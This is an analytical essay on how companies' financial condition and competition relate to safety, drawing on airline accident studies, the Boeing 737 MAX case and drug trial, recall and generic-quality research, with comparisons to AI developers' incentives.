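Groff wrote the report after a crash at a small airline, Chalk's Ocean Airways. In December 2005, a wing came off one of its seaplanes shortly after take-off from Miami, killing all 20 people on board. Investigators blamed the airline for failing to find and properly repair cracks in the wing, and the FAA for failing to correct the airline's poor maintenance. Before the crash, a Department of Transportation analyst learned that Chalk's had cancelled flights several times for maintenance, and raised this with the FAA's inspector.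 The analyst then postponed a decision on Chalk's fitness, partly because a buyer might soon take over the airline.

According to Groff, the FAA's own guidance suggested that the agency should have increased its checks because of the airline's finances and staff turnover. A single crash can't establish that a lack of money caused the bad repairs, but this is the kind of failure we would expect if small airlines have more freedom to let standards slip when money is short.

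### Studies that disagree

Before Rose, the economist Devra Golbe had found no clear link. Golbe's 1986 study, *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry*, covered 11 large domestic airlines from 1963 to 1970. The more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Golbe had at most 88 airline-years of data, while Rose had 726. When Rose split the data into ten-year periods, higher profits were still associated with fewer accidents, but the uncertainty doubled and the result was no longer conclusive. Golbe's sample was probably too small to detect an effect of this size. Golbe also studied only large, established airlines, at a time when the government still limited competition. Rose, too, found little effect among the largest airlines.

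A study of Canadian airlines is harder to reconcile with Rose's. In *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) measured financial health by debt instead of profit, because an airline that neglects maintenance saves money and looks healthier until something breaks. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, describe the study's results on debt and safety as mixed. Groff reports that, among small Canadian airlines, higher profits went with more accidents, the opposite of Rose's result. Airlines that spent more on maintenance per flight had fewer accidents.

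The objection to using profits is sound, but it doesn't explain Rose's finding. If airlines boosted their profits by neglecting maintenance, high profits would tend to come before accidents. Rose found that low profits did, so such neglect would have hidden part of the link between low profits and accidents. It might explain the Canadian result, but later researchers disagree about what that result was. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) summarises the Canadian study as finding fewer accidents at airlines that performed better financially.

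Credit ratings avoid some of the problems with profits as a measure, since they reflect what lenders expect. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, found that airlines rated one full letter higher had a 10% lower probability of a mishap. Groff points out that only the largest airlines issue bonds, so the result suggests that finances matter at large airlines too. But Phillips and Sertsios object that the study only compares airlines with one another. A well-run airline could have a better rating and fewer accidents even if its finances had no effect on safety.

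### Near bankruptcy and in it

Phillips and Sertsios asked whether airlines behave differently when they are close to bankruptcy than when they are bankrupt. They studied 21 American airlines from 1997 to 2008, in a working paper whose final version appeared in 2013. They measured distress by using share prices and debts to estimate an airline's chance of defaulting in the next quarter. Bankruptcy meant Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court protection while it renegotiates its debts.

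| Airline's condition | Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | Average delay of late flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the sample | 5.8 | 52 minutes |
| 60% chance of default | 7.7 | 65 minutes |
| Bankrupt | 5.3 | 43 minutes |

So service got worse as bankruptcy approached and recovered during bankruptcy. Phillips and Sertsios's explanation is that an airline that cuts quality saves money now and loses customers later, but if it fails in the meantime, its creditors bear that loss. They compare the cut in quality to "an involuntary loan from consumers". In bankruptcy, the airline can stop paying interest on most of its debts, and its managers have to convince a judge that it has a future, which gives them a reason to win customers back.

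The recovery fits poorly with the simplest version of Shavell's judgment-proof argument. A bankrupt airline presumably has no more to lose than one close to bankruptcy, yet it gave better service. Managers' time horizons may matter as much as the company's assets. A high chance of default acts like a high discount rate, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms. An AI developer that expects to run out of money within a year may therefore be more dangerous than an equally poor one whose survival is secure.

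However, Phillips and Sertsios measured service, not safety. They left out accidents because there were too few. They cited earlier research in which airlines with better service also tended to be safer. But passengers notice lost luggage and can't see poor maintenance, so a bankrupt airline trying to win them back has more reason to improve its baggage handling than its maintenance. The results also depend on a statistical adjustment for the possibility that bad service causes financial trouble. Without it, the effect of financial distress on service was smaller and could have been due to chance.

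### Whether the link survives as accidents become rare

Financial pressure has affected airline safety much less than general progress has. In the ten years after deregulation, the American accident rate was 54% lower than in the ten years before, despite the extra competition. *Fear of Flying?* reports that accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, which is evidence against large-scale neglect of maintenance. By comparison, Rose estimated that a typical rise in profits lowered accidents by about 7%.

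Recent studies have used larger samples. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020), in *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry*, examined 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009 and found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines and at those that spent more on maintenance. The results for debt and ready cash were less consistent. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, extended the comparison to 372 airlines in 70 countries up to 2016 and again found fewer accidents at profitable airlines.

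*Flying safe* also reports that, after allowing for finances, airlines had fewer accidents if their chief executives had served longer and if they were based in countries with stronger law enforcement. Walker worked on all three of these international studies, and they cover overlapping years, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

Changes in fuel prices come closer to a natural experiment. Stamolampros analysed monthly accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more of these events, or about one extra every two months across the industry.

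That seems too large to be the effect of profits alone. Fuel makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's operating costs, so a 10% rise in fuel prices would reduce the margin by about two or three percentage points if the airline couldn't raise fares. By Rose's estimate, this should lead to only 2% or 3% more accidents. Higher fuel prices might also affect safety directly, for example by encouraging airlines to carry less spare fuel. Or the estimated effect of fuel prices may be too high, since it was statistically significant only when the analysis allowed for a three-month delay.

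Stamolampros also tried to find out whether managers' decisions or stressed staff were responsible. Violations of workplace safety rules rose after fuel became more expensive, and they helped predict accidents, while job satisfaction did not, which points towards managers' decisions. But the satisfaction scores covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so the test could easily have missed an effect of low morale.

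BYU, the university behind Peter Madsen's 2013 study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, reports that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One interpretation is that a manager who is just short of a target can reach it by trimming safety spending, while a manager who is far short cannot. If that is right, an AI developer might be most tempted to cut testing when it is close to a revenue figure it has promised its investors, even if it has plenty of money.

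None of these studies uses data from after 2016, and accidents are now so rare that the original test is hard to repeat. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* counts six aircraft lost in accidents that year, three of them with deaths. An effect as large as Rose's would change the number of fatal accidents by about one every five years. The link may well persist, but researchers would have to look for it in smaller incidents, and the data on those depend on what airlines choose to report.

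### Relief from distress and further enrichment

The airline evidence mostly compares companies that are losing money with companies that are getting by. Between 1981 and 1986, the average margin in Rose's data was −0.8% for small airlines, 1.9% for medium ones and 2.3% for large ones. Hardly any of these companies had money to spare, so the study provides very little evidence about how accident rates change when a financially comfortable airline becomes rich.

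Taken literally, Rose's equation implies that an airline whose margin rose from 5% to 50% would have about 35% fewer accidents, but no airline in the data was anywhere near that profitable. There are also good reasons to expect the benefit to shrink as margins rise. An airline can improve safety by paying for wing inspections, replacement parts and pilot training, but once it has done all the work that engineers recommend, spending more adds little. The regulator also requires a minimum level of care, so the main danger is that an airline short of cash will fall below it.

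AI developers have no equivalent list of measures known to prevent a catastrophe. A poor developer may skip tests that it knows how to run, and rescuing it from insolvency could then help much as rescuing an airline would. Even a rich developer may run every test it has and still not know whether its model is safe. It can spend its extra money on safety research, but the research may not succeed.

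A richer AI developer can also create new dangers, because it trains more capable models, whose failures could do more harm. A richer airline, by contrast, usually flies more of the same kinds of aircraft, which manufacturers have designed and regulators have approved.

It also isn't obvious which AI developers count as distressed. Anthropic's latest quarterly loss was larger than its revenue, which would normally mean collapse for an airline. But investors value the company so highly that a measure based on share prices and debts, like Phillips and Sertsios's, would probably place it far from default. That could change quickly if investors lost confidence while it still had spending commitments to meet, and the airline evidence suggests that this would be a dangerous time.

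Safety spending alone wouldn't show whether a developer was becoming safer or more reckless. Groff notes that an airline's maintenance costs may rise because it is taking more care or because its planes are in worse condition. Likewise, an AI developer might double its safety budget because it has become more cautious or because its latest model has persistent safety problems.

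## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had far more money than most of the airlines in those studies when it developed the 737 MAX. It was one of two companies that dominated the market for large airliners, it had built aircraft for about a century, and its gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018. Two nearly new MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harsher judgments therefore deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, presentations and test records.

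### The order that changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing didn't plan to do the same. In January 2011, James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. He added that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old design.

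That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them an updated 737 that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched it in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

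An industry analyst put the cost of the update at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing had also recently struggled with a new design, the 787, which was years late in 2011 and had accumulated production losses of more than $26 billion by early 2015.

Updating the 737 wasn't obviously reckless. Airbus had made the same choice with the A320, and new designs have dangers too. Regulators grounded the newly designed 787 worldwide in 2013 after batteries caught fire on two aircraft. The MAX's problems came from how Boeing adapted the old design.

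### One sensor and no simulator

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could cause a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when the nose was not too high.

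Boeing expected pilots to notice such a failure and correct it. Federal guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots, and Boeing maintained that it didn't have to.

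Simulator training might have prepared pilots better, but Boeing had made avoiding it a design objective. If pilots could move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator sessions, airlines would save money and have another reason not to switch to Airbus. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing about $391 million.

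This objective also influenced the aircraft's design. In 2013, managers rejected a system for cross-checking the aircraft's speed readings, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the added power. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request. Five months later, the FAA provisionally approved training that pilots could complete on a computer in about two hours.

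Some of the people in charge were also badly informed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 change, but told investigators that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and hadn't heard about the ten-second test. Yet a Boeing employee had asked in 2015 about the single sensor. Teal was responsible for the design but supervised no engineers: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". A large company can afford experts who spot a danger, but its size also makes their warnings less likely to reach the people who make the decisions.

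### Two crashes and a grounding

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record what they had done. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft from Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

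Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the crash also required other failures. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that the investigators highlighted the reliance on a single sensor. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) describes the other failures, which included errors by pilots facing several alerts at once, a sensor calibration error that mechanics missed, and the lack of a record of the previous flight's problems.

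In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed three days after the crash. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking company.

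Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought this account incomplete. It concluded that a bird had probably knocked off part of the sensor, and pointed out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. It also believed the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

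The NTSB may well be right about the crew, but an airliner should not depend on a pilot reacting perfectly when one sensor fails, especially after a test pilot had reacted too slowly. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly, and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### The money Boeing had and the money it lost

While it developed and sold the MAX, Boeing paid large sums to its shareholders through dividends and by buying back its own shares, which usually raises the value of those that remain. The House committee cites the economist William Lazonick's calculations of these payments.

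| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share buybacks, 2013–2019 | $43.1 billion |
| Dividends, 2013–2019 | $17.4 billion |
| Estimated cost of a new aircraft | $10 billion |
| Estimated cost of updating the 737 | $3 billion |
| Possible discount to Southwest for simulator training | Up to about $0.4 billion |
| Cost of the crashes to Boeing by January 2020 | Nearly $19 billion |

The payments to shareholders totaled $60.5 billion, six times the cost of developing a new aircraft. The extra $7 billion for a new design would have been about 12% of that sum. The most obvious improvement to MCAS was to use the second sensor, which was already on the aircraft, so it required no new part.

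Boeing also had a lot to lose, which by Shavell's reasoning should have made it careful. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly three times what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. If avoiding simulator training had saved Boeing only the discount to Southwest, it would have made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by less than about two percentage points.

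Boeing stood to lose more than that discount, because a training requirement could also have cost it sales. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so losing an order for 100 aircraft would have cost it up to $1.5 billion. Avoiding that loss would have justified raising the chance of disaster by at most eight percentage points. But the FAA estimated that there would be 15 more crashes without a fix, which implied that another one was almost certain.

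Boeing's conduct was bad for its own shareholders, which Shavell's model doesn't explain. Its managers probably underestimated the danger, and they also had personal reasons to keep to the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight. Keeping to the schedule was certain to save money right away, while a crash might never happen, or might happen after the people responsible had changed jobs.

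Investors didn't push Boeing to be more cautious either. Its share price rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one. Much of the eventual cost came from the grounding, which stopped deliveries and left Boeing owing compensation to airlines. A rich AI developer may similarly have little to fear from a first accident unless someone can make it withdraw the model.

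### Safety checks by Boeing's own employees

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. These employees know the product well, but they still work for the manufacturer. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 approval tasks for the MAX to Boeing (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

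That month, Boeing presented a survey of the employees who did this work. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, but didn't report them to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the two crashes.

The FAA's managers also sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. This complicates Rose's suggestion that closer FAA attention may protect large airlines. A large company may attract more inspectors but also have more influence over their managers.

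The FAA's penalties were too small to change Boeing's behavior much. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 enforcement investigations and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the years when most of the violations occurred.

Still, delegation can't be the whole explanation. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. The system seems to have worked well when manufacturers reported what they found, but it made it hard for the FAA to notice when they didn't.

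More government inspectors might not have stopped MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS and concluded in a draft that Boeing had broken no rules, so more inspectors enforcing the same rules could have approved it too. AI developers do much of their own safety testing, and they agree far less than aircraft makers do about which tests a safe product must pass.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them

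Rivalry with Airbus had a well-documented effect on Boeing. Boeing abandoned its preference for a new aircraft within seven months, after a major customer turned to Airbus. Schedule and cost pressure continued throughout the programme. In 2012, for example, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's electronics testing to save money.

Boeing had one serious rival and plenty of money, and it still cut corners. This fits poorly with the race models in which having few competitors makes companies more careful. It fits better with Polborn's 2025 model, in which having two competitors is the worst case. When there are only two sellers, every order one loses goes to the other.

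One case can't show that five aircraft makers would have been safer than two. Airbus faced the same competition, and its updated aircraft had no comparable crashes. Competition explains Boeing's hurry, but not why it used one sensor when it had two, or why it withheld what it knew.

Boeing could also stop for safety when the problem was clear and the delay was short. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it suspended MAX flights for less than a week because a supplier might have delivered faulty engine parts. Simulator training, by contrast, would have been a lasting cost for every airline that bought the aircraft, to guard against a danger that many people at Boeing considered remote.

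The case for blaming shareholder pressure is weaker. Lazonick suggested that payouts to shareholders may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis. The payouts were enormous, but when managers turned down safety features, they recorded cost, schedule and training as their reasons. Demands for higher returns may have led to tighter cost targets, but competition with Airbus would have done the same, and the two effects are hard to separate.

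A popular but even weaker claim is that Boeing began to put business ahead of engineering when it merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the committee that accountants had gradually displaced engineers.

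The employees may be right, but their explanation is still mainly a narrative, given after the crashes, when everyone was looking for a cause. Nobody has compared Boeing's safety effort before and after the merger, and Boeing didn't decide to build the MAX until fourteen years after the merger. Boeing also had serious design problems before the merger. The NTSB eventually attributed two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, which together killed 157 people, to a fault in the rudder controls.

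### The door plug and the years since

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and criticised the FAA's oversight.

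In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned its general manager that tired employees and production pressure were endangering quality. When they met, Pierson said the military would have stopped production. By his account, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Pierson's warning is more relevant to the door-plug accident than to the two crashes, which resulted mainly from the design of MCAS.

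The accident also casts doubt on the idea that payouts to shareholders were the main problem. Boeing had ended share buybacks in 2019 and dividends in 2020, and it had lost money every year since the grounding. Perhaps habits from the earlier period survived, or the loss of experienced workers during the pandemic made things worse. Boeing had serious safety failures both when it was very rich and when it was losing billions.

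After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and didn't allow an increase to 42 until October 2025. The limit gave Boeing a much stronger financial reason to improve than the $12 million settlement had, because Boeing couldn't increase production until it satisfied the regulator. A similar rule for AI might stop a developer from training a larger model until outside evaluators had approved its safety checks.

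The authorities have since eased some of the pressure on Boeing. In September 2025, the FAA again let Boeing's employees issue final safety certificates for some individual MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. In November 2025, a judge dismissed a criminal charge that Boeing had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department had requested the dismissal after Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion.

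Boeing has kept expanding production in 2026. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that chief executive Kelly Ortberg blamed slow wing production for the delay in stabilizing production at 47 aircraft a month. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* describes him as cautious about raising the rate to 52. In late November, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

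The FAA has also approved the largest MAX, the 737-10, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Boeing (2026) lists an improved angle-of-attack system among the 737-10's safety features. The smallest version, the MAX 7, also took a long time to approve. *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (2026) reports that in early December Boeing was days from delivering the first one to Southwest. Boeing is clearly moving more slowly than it did in 2018, but the FAA controls its approvals and wing production limits its output, so it is hard to tell how much of the slower pace is due to Boeing's own caution.

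## Drug companies: trial decisions, recalls and generic quality

Boeing was large, rich and in fierce competition with Airbus at the same time, so we can't tell from its history how much each of these mattered. Drug companies vary more. They have anywhere from one to dozens of products in development, and some have plenty of cash while others have heavy debts. The same company may also be the only seller of one medicine and one of many sellers of another. There are good records on drug companies because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes them test medicines in stages, inspects their factories and collects reports of harm.

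A new medicine normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests whether it is safe, typically in fewer than 30 people. Phase II, with up to a few hundred patients, also tests whether it works, and Phase III repeats the test on as many as several thousand. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one. At large companies in the 1980s and 1990s, the average cost was about $15 million for Phase I, $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III.

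### Companies with only one drug to lose

Those costs come from earlier research cited in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004), a study of how companies decide whether to continue drug trials. It followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all owned by publicly traded companies. Established companies, which typically had revenue of more than $13 billion a year, owned 139 of the drugs. The other 96 belonged to small companies with revenue of under $30 million, no products on the market and often only one drug in development. The study also separated the small companies with more than $30 million in cash from those with less.

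| | Established companies | Small companies with little cash | Small companies with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share that entered Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Share of those that entered Phase III within three more years | 35% | 25% | 3% |

Small companies were more likely than established ones to go ahead with Phase II, and their results were worse. Tumours shrank in 12% of patients in the established companies' Phase II trials, 6% in the small companies' trials and 4% in the trials of small companies with ample cash. By the time of the study, 15% of the established companies' drugs had reached the market, compared with 6% of the small companies' drugs.

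Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers of a small company don't want to abandon their only project. If they do, the company may close or start new research in which their expertise is worth much less. Senior executives at an established company choose among many drugs and have no special reason to protect any one.

In an invented example, a Phase II trial costs $24 million, success would be worth $200 million, and the company could sell its rights to the drug for $6 million if it stopped now. Shareholders should want the trial if its chance of success is at least 15%, because 15% of $200 million is $30 million, which covers the trial and the lost sale. But if continuing the project is worth another $20 million to the managers, they will want to go ahead even at 5%.

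They can do so without persuading anyone if the company has $24 million in the bank. If it has no cash, they must persuade new investors to pay, and those investors would want at least a 12% chance of success to break even on average. Spare money can pay for safety work, but here it also lets managers go ahead without the investors who might have stopped them.

The gap between small and established companies hardly changed when Guedj and Scharfstein allowed for the size of each drug's potential market and the novelty of its approach. This is evidence against the explanation that small companies were taking sensible risks for bigger rewards. Their successful drugs also sold less, averaging about $13 million in their first year on the market, compared with $100 million for the established companies' drugs, though this comparison covers only 24 drugs.

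Honest optimism is harder to rule out. Guedj and Scharfstein accept that managers who overestimate their drug's prospects would behave the same way as managers protecting their jobs. Small companies may also start with weaker drugs. Companies choose what to test for commercial as well as scientific reasons, so their success rates are difficult to compare. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, treats this selection as the central problem.

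The figures for small companies with ample cash suggest that something other than reluctance to quit was involved. Reluctance should add failures without reducing successes, so if these companies had started with equally good drugs, about the same share should have reached Phase III as at other companies. But only 1 of their 41 drugs did so within the time limits (2%), compared with 7 of 55 at small companies with little cash (13%) and 22 of 139 at established companies (16%). The small companies with ample cash may have started with worse drugs or been slower to begin Phase III, and with numbers this small, some of the gap could be chance.

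When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that also counts later progress, small companies with ample cash and those with little looked much alike at Phase III. Both moved drugs forward at less than half the rate of established companies. The difference between them remained clearer at the earlier decision to enter Phase II, which those with ample cash did at 2.2 times the rate of established companies and those with little cash at 1.2 times. The cash itself may not explain this difference, because a company that already intends to run a Phase II trial has a reason to raise money for it.

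There is fairly strong evidence that small companies keep drugs in development longer than established companies do. By the time of the study, established companies had abandoned, or appeared to have abandoned, 43% of their drugs, compared with 25% for small companies.

Even a very large AI developer can resemble the small drug companies in this respect. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from frontier models, whereas Google could fall back on advertising. A developer can drop one faulty model and train another, so its reluctance would probably show when it had to consider pausing for a long time or giving up a training method it couldn't make safe. If it had years of cash in hand, nobody outside could force the decision. Belonging to a larger company might not help much either, if the parent thought its other businesses would fail without AI.

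The comparison is also limited because tumour shrinkage measures whether a drug works, not whether it is dangerous. By persisting, the small companies wasted shareholders' money and gave cancer patients treatments that were unlikely to help them, but they still had to get through Phase III and satisfy the FDA before they could sell the drugs.

### Debt and recalls

Once a medicine is on sale, much of the remaining danger comes from how it is made. The FDA's manufacturing rules leave many decisions to managers. For example, a company must train its employees but can decide how rigorously (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health*). Companies usually recall a product if they discover a dangerous defect after it has left the factory, so researchers often use recalls to measure quality.

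Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

Bad managers might both borrow too much and run poor factories, which was a problem for the airline studies too. Kini and colleagues dealt with this by studying events that individual companies didn't cause, namely two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries and the financial crisis. Companies with more debt falling due when the crisis began were more likely to have recalls afterwards. They had arranged those loans before the crisis, so the timing of their trouble was largely bad luck. This makes the study better evidence than most of the airline research that a shortage of money harms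 safety.

*Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), a preliminary draft of a related study, is the best guide to the size of the effect. It covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. In an average year, about 6.7% of the companies in the comparison had a recall. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of indebtedness raised the probability of a recall by 1.3 percentage points, about a fifth of that average. The same move in research spending, relative to the company's size, lowered it by about as much.

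Debt therefore seems to matter, but it is far from the main reason that products fail. In the same draft, companies had more recalls if they bought from more suppliers or if the chief executive earned much more than the next layer of managers. Kini and colleagues suggest that a large pay gap encourages senior managers to take risks in the hope of getting the top job.

Recalls cost shareholders more than the crashes in the airline research did. Share prices fell by an average of 1.7%, or $286 million per company, around the announcement, although the median loss was only about $37 million. Rivals' shares also fell slightly, even though rivals might have been expected to gain customers. Kini and colleagues think investors expected tighter regulation of the whole industry. That supports Trout's point that one AI developer's accident could damage all of them, which gives each developer some reason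 to care about the others' safety.

Together with the cancer trials, these results suggest that the effect of more money depends on what managers couldn't do without it. As with struggling airlines, more money helps when managers are skipping checks they can't afford. But a manager who wants to continue a doubtful project, and needs outside money to do it, will be less careful with a bigger budget. Extra funding could likewise let an AI developer continue with a model that sceptical investors would have refused to finance.

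### Competition when buyers can see only the price

In their draft, Kini and colleagues also found more recalls at companies with a larger market share. Some of that is because these companies sell more products, but the researchers interpret it as a sign that companies facing less competition let quality slip. Research on generic drugs suggests the opposite.

A generic drug is a copy of an existing medicine. Since 1984, generic makers have only had to show the FDA that their drug is equivalent to the original, without repeating the long clinical trials. Many companies can therefore sell the same medicine, and they compete mainly on price.

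*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) measured this competition using the FDA's list of approved medicines and compared it with recalls caused by manufacturing faults. Roddel reports that it covered 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014. Where competition was stronger, companies had more recalls for serious defects, which can injure or kill, but fewer for minor ones, such as small labelling mistakes.

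If competition had only made factories worse, both kinds of recall should have increased. The difference probably arose because managers have little choice about recalling a drug that might kill someone, but can often avoid recalling one with a faulty label. Companies start nearly all medical recalls themselves, as Ball explains in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*. Under pressure to save money, managers seem to have skipped recalls for minor problems.

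This matters for judging AI developers by the incidents they disclose. A company under pressure might report fewer small failures while having more large ones, and the falling total would look like progress.

A better measure would come from people outside the company. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses one such measure, reports of serious harm to patients. The FDA treats factory locations as confidential, so Noh and colleagues worked them out from drug labels. They matched drugs made in the United States with drugs made in emerging economies that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. The designs were equivalent, so any difference in harm probably came from manufacturing.

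Researchers matched 2,443 drugs, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, and 93% of those from emerging economies came from India. After adjusting for sales volume and other factors, they found 54% more reports of hospitalisation, disability, death and other serious outcomes for the Indian drugs. Older generics, which face the toughest price competition, accounted for the difference.

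Ball, who also worked on that study, described how price competition could cause this in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025). Suppose a careful factory can make a tablet for 5 cents and a careless one can make it for 4 cents. Buyers would pay 2 cents extra for the careful factory's tablet if they could recognise it, but they can't, so they choose the cheaper one. The careful factory has to drop its extra checks or stop making the drug, and buyers save 1 cent but lose something worth 2 cents to them. With only a few sellers, the price might stay at 7 cents and the careful factory could survive. As more sellers enter, the price falls towards 4 cents.

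If this explanation is right, showing buyers the quality of drugs should help. Ball and other researchers tested this by showing thousands of people drug labels with star ratings. Both consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. People may behave differently with their own money, but the experiment suggests that they would respond to quality if they knew about it.

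Differences in inspection could also explain the harm. The FDA has usually visited American factories with little or no notice, while giving Indian ones weeks or months to prepare. It recently tried unannounced inspections in India, and Ball and colleagues compared the results with those of earlier announced visits to the same factories. The odds of the worst rating were nearly 250% higher when inspections were unannounced. If 10% of announced inspections had ended in the worst rating, for example, that increase would bring the share to about 28%. Some of the rise might reflect which factories the FDA chose for unannounced inspections, and the research is still a working paper.

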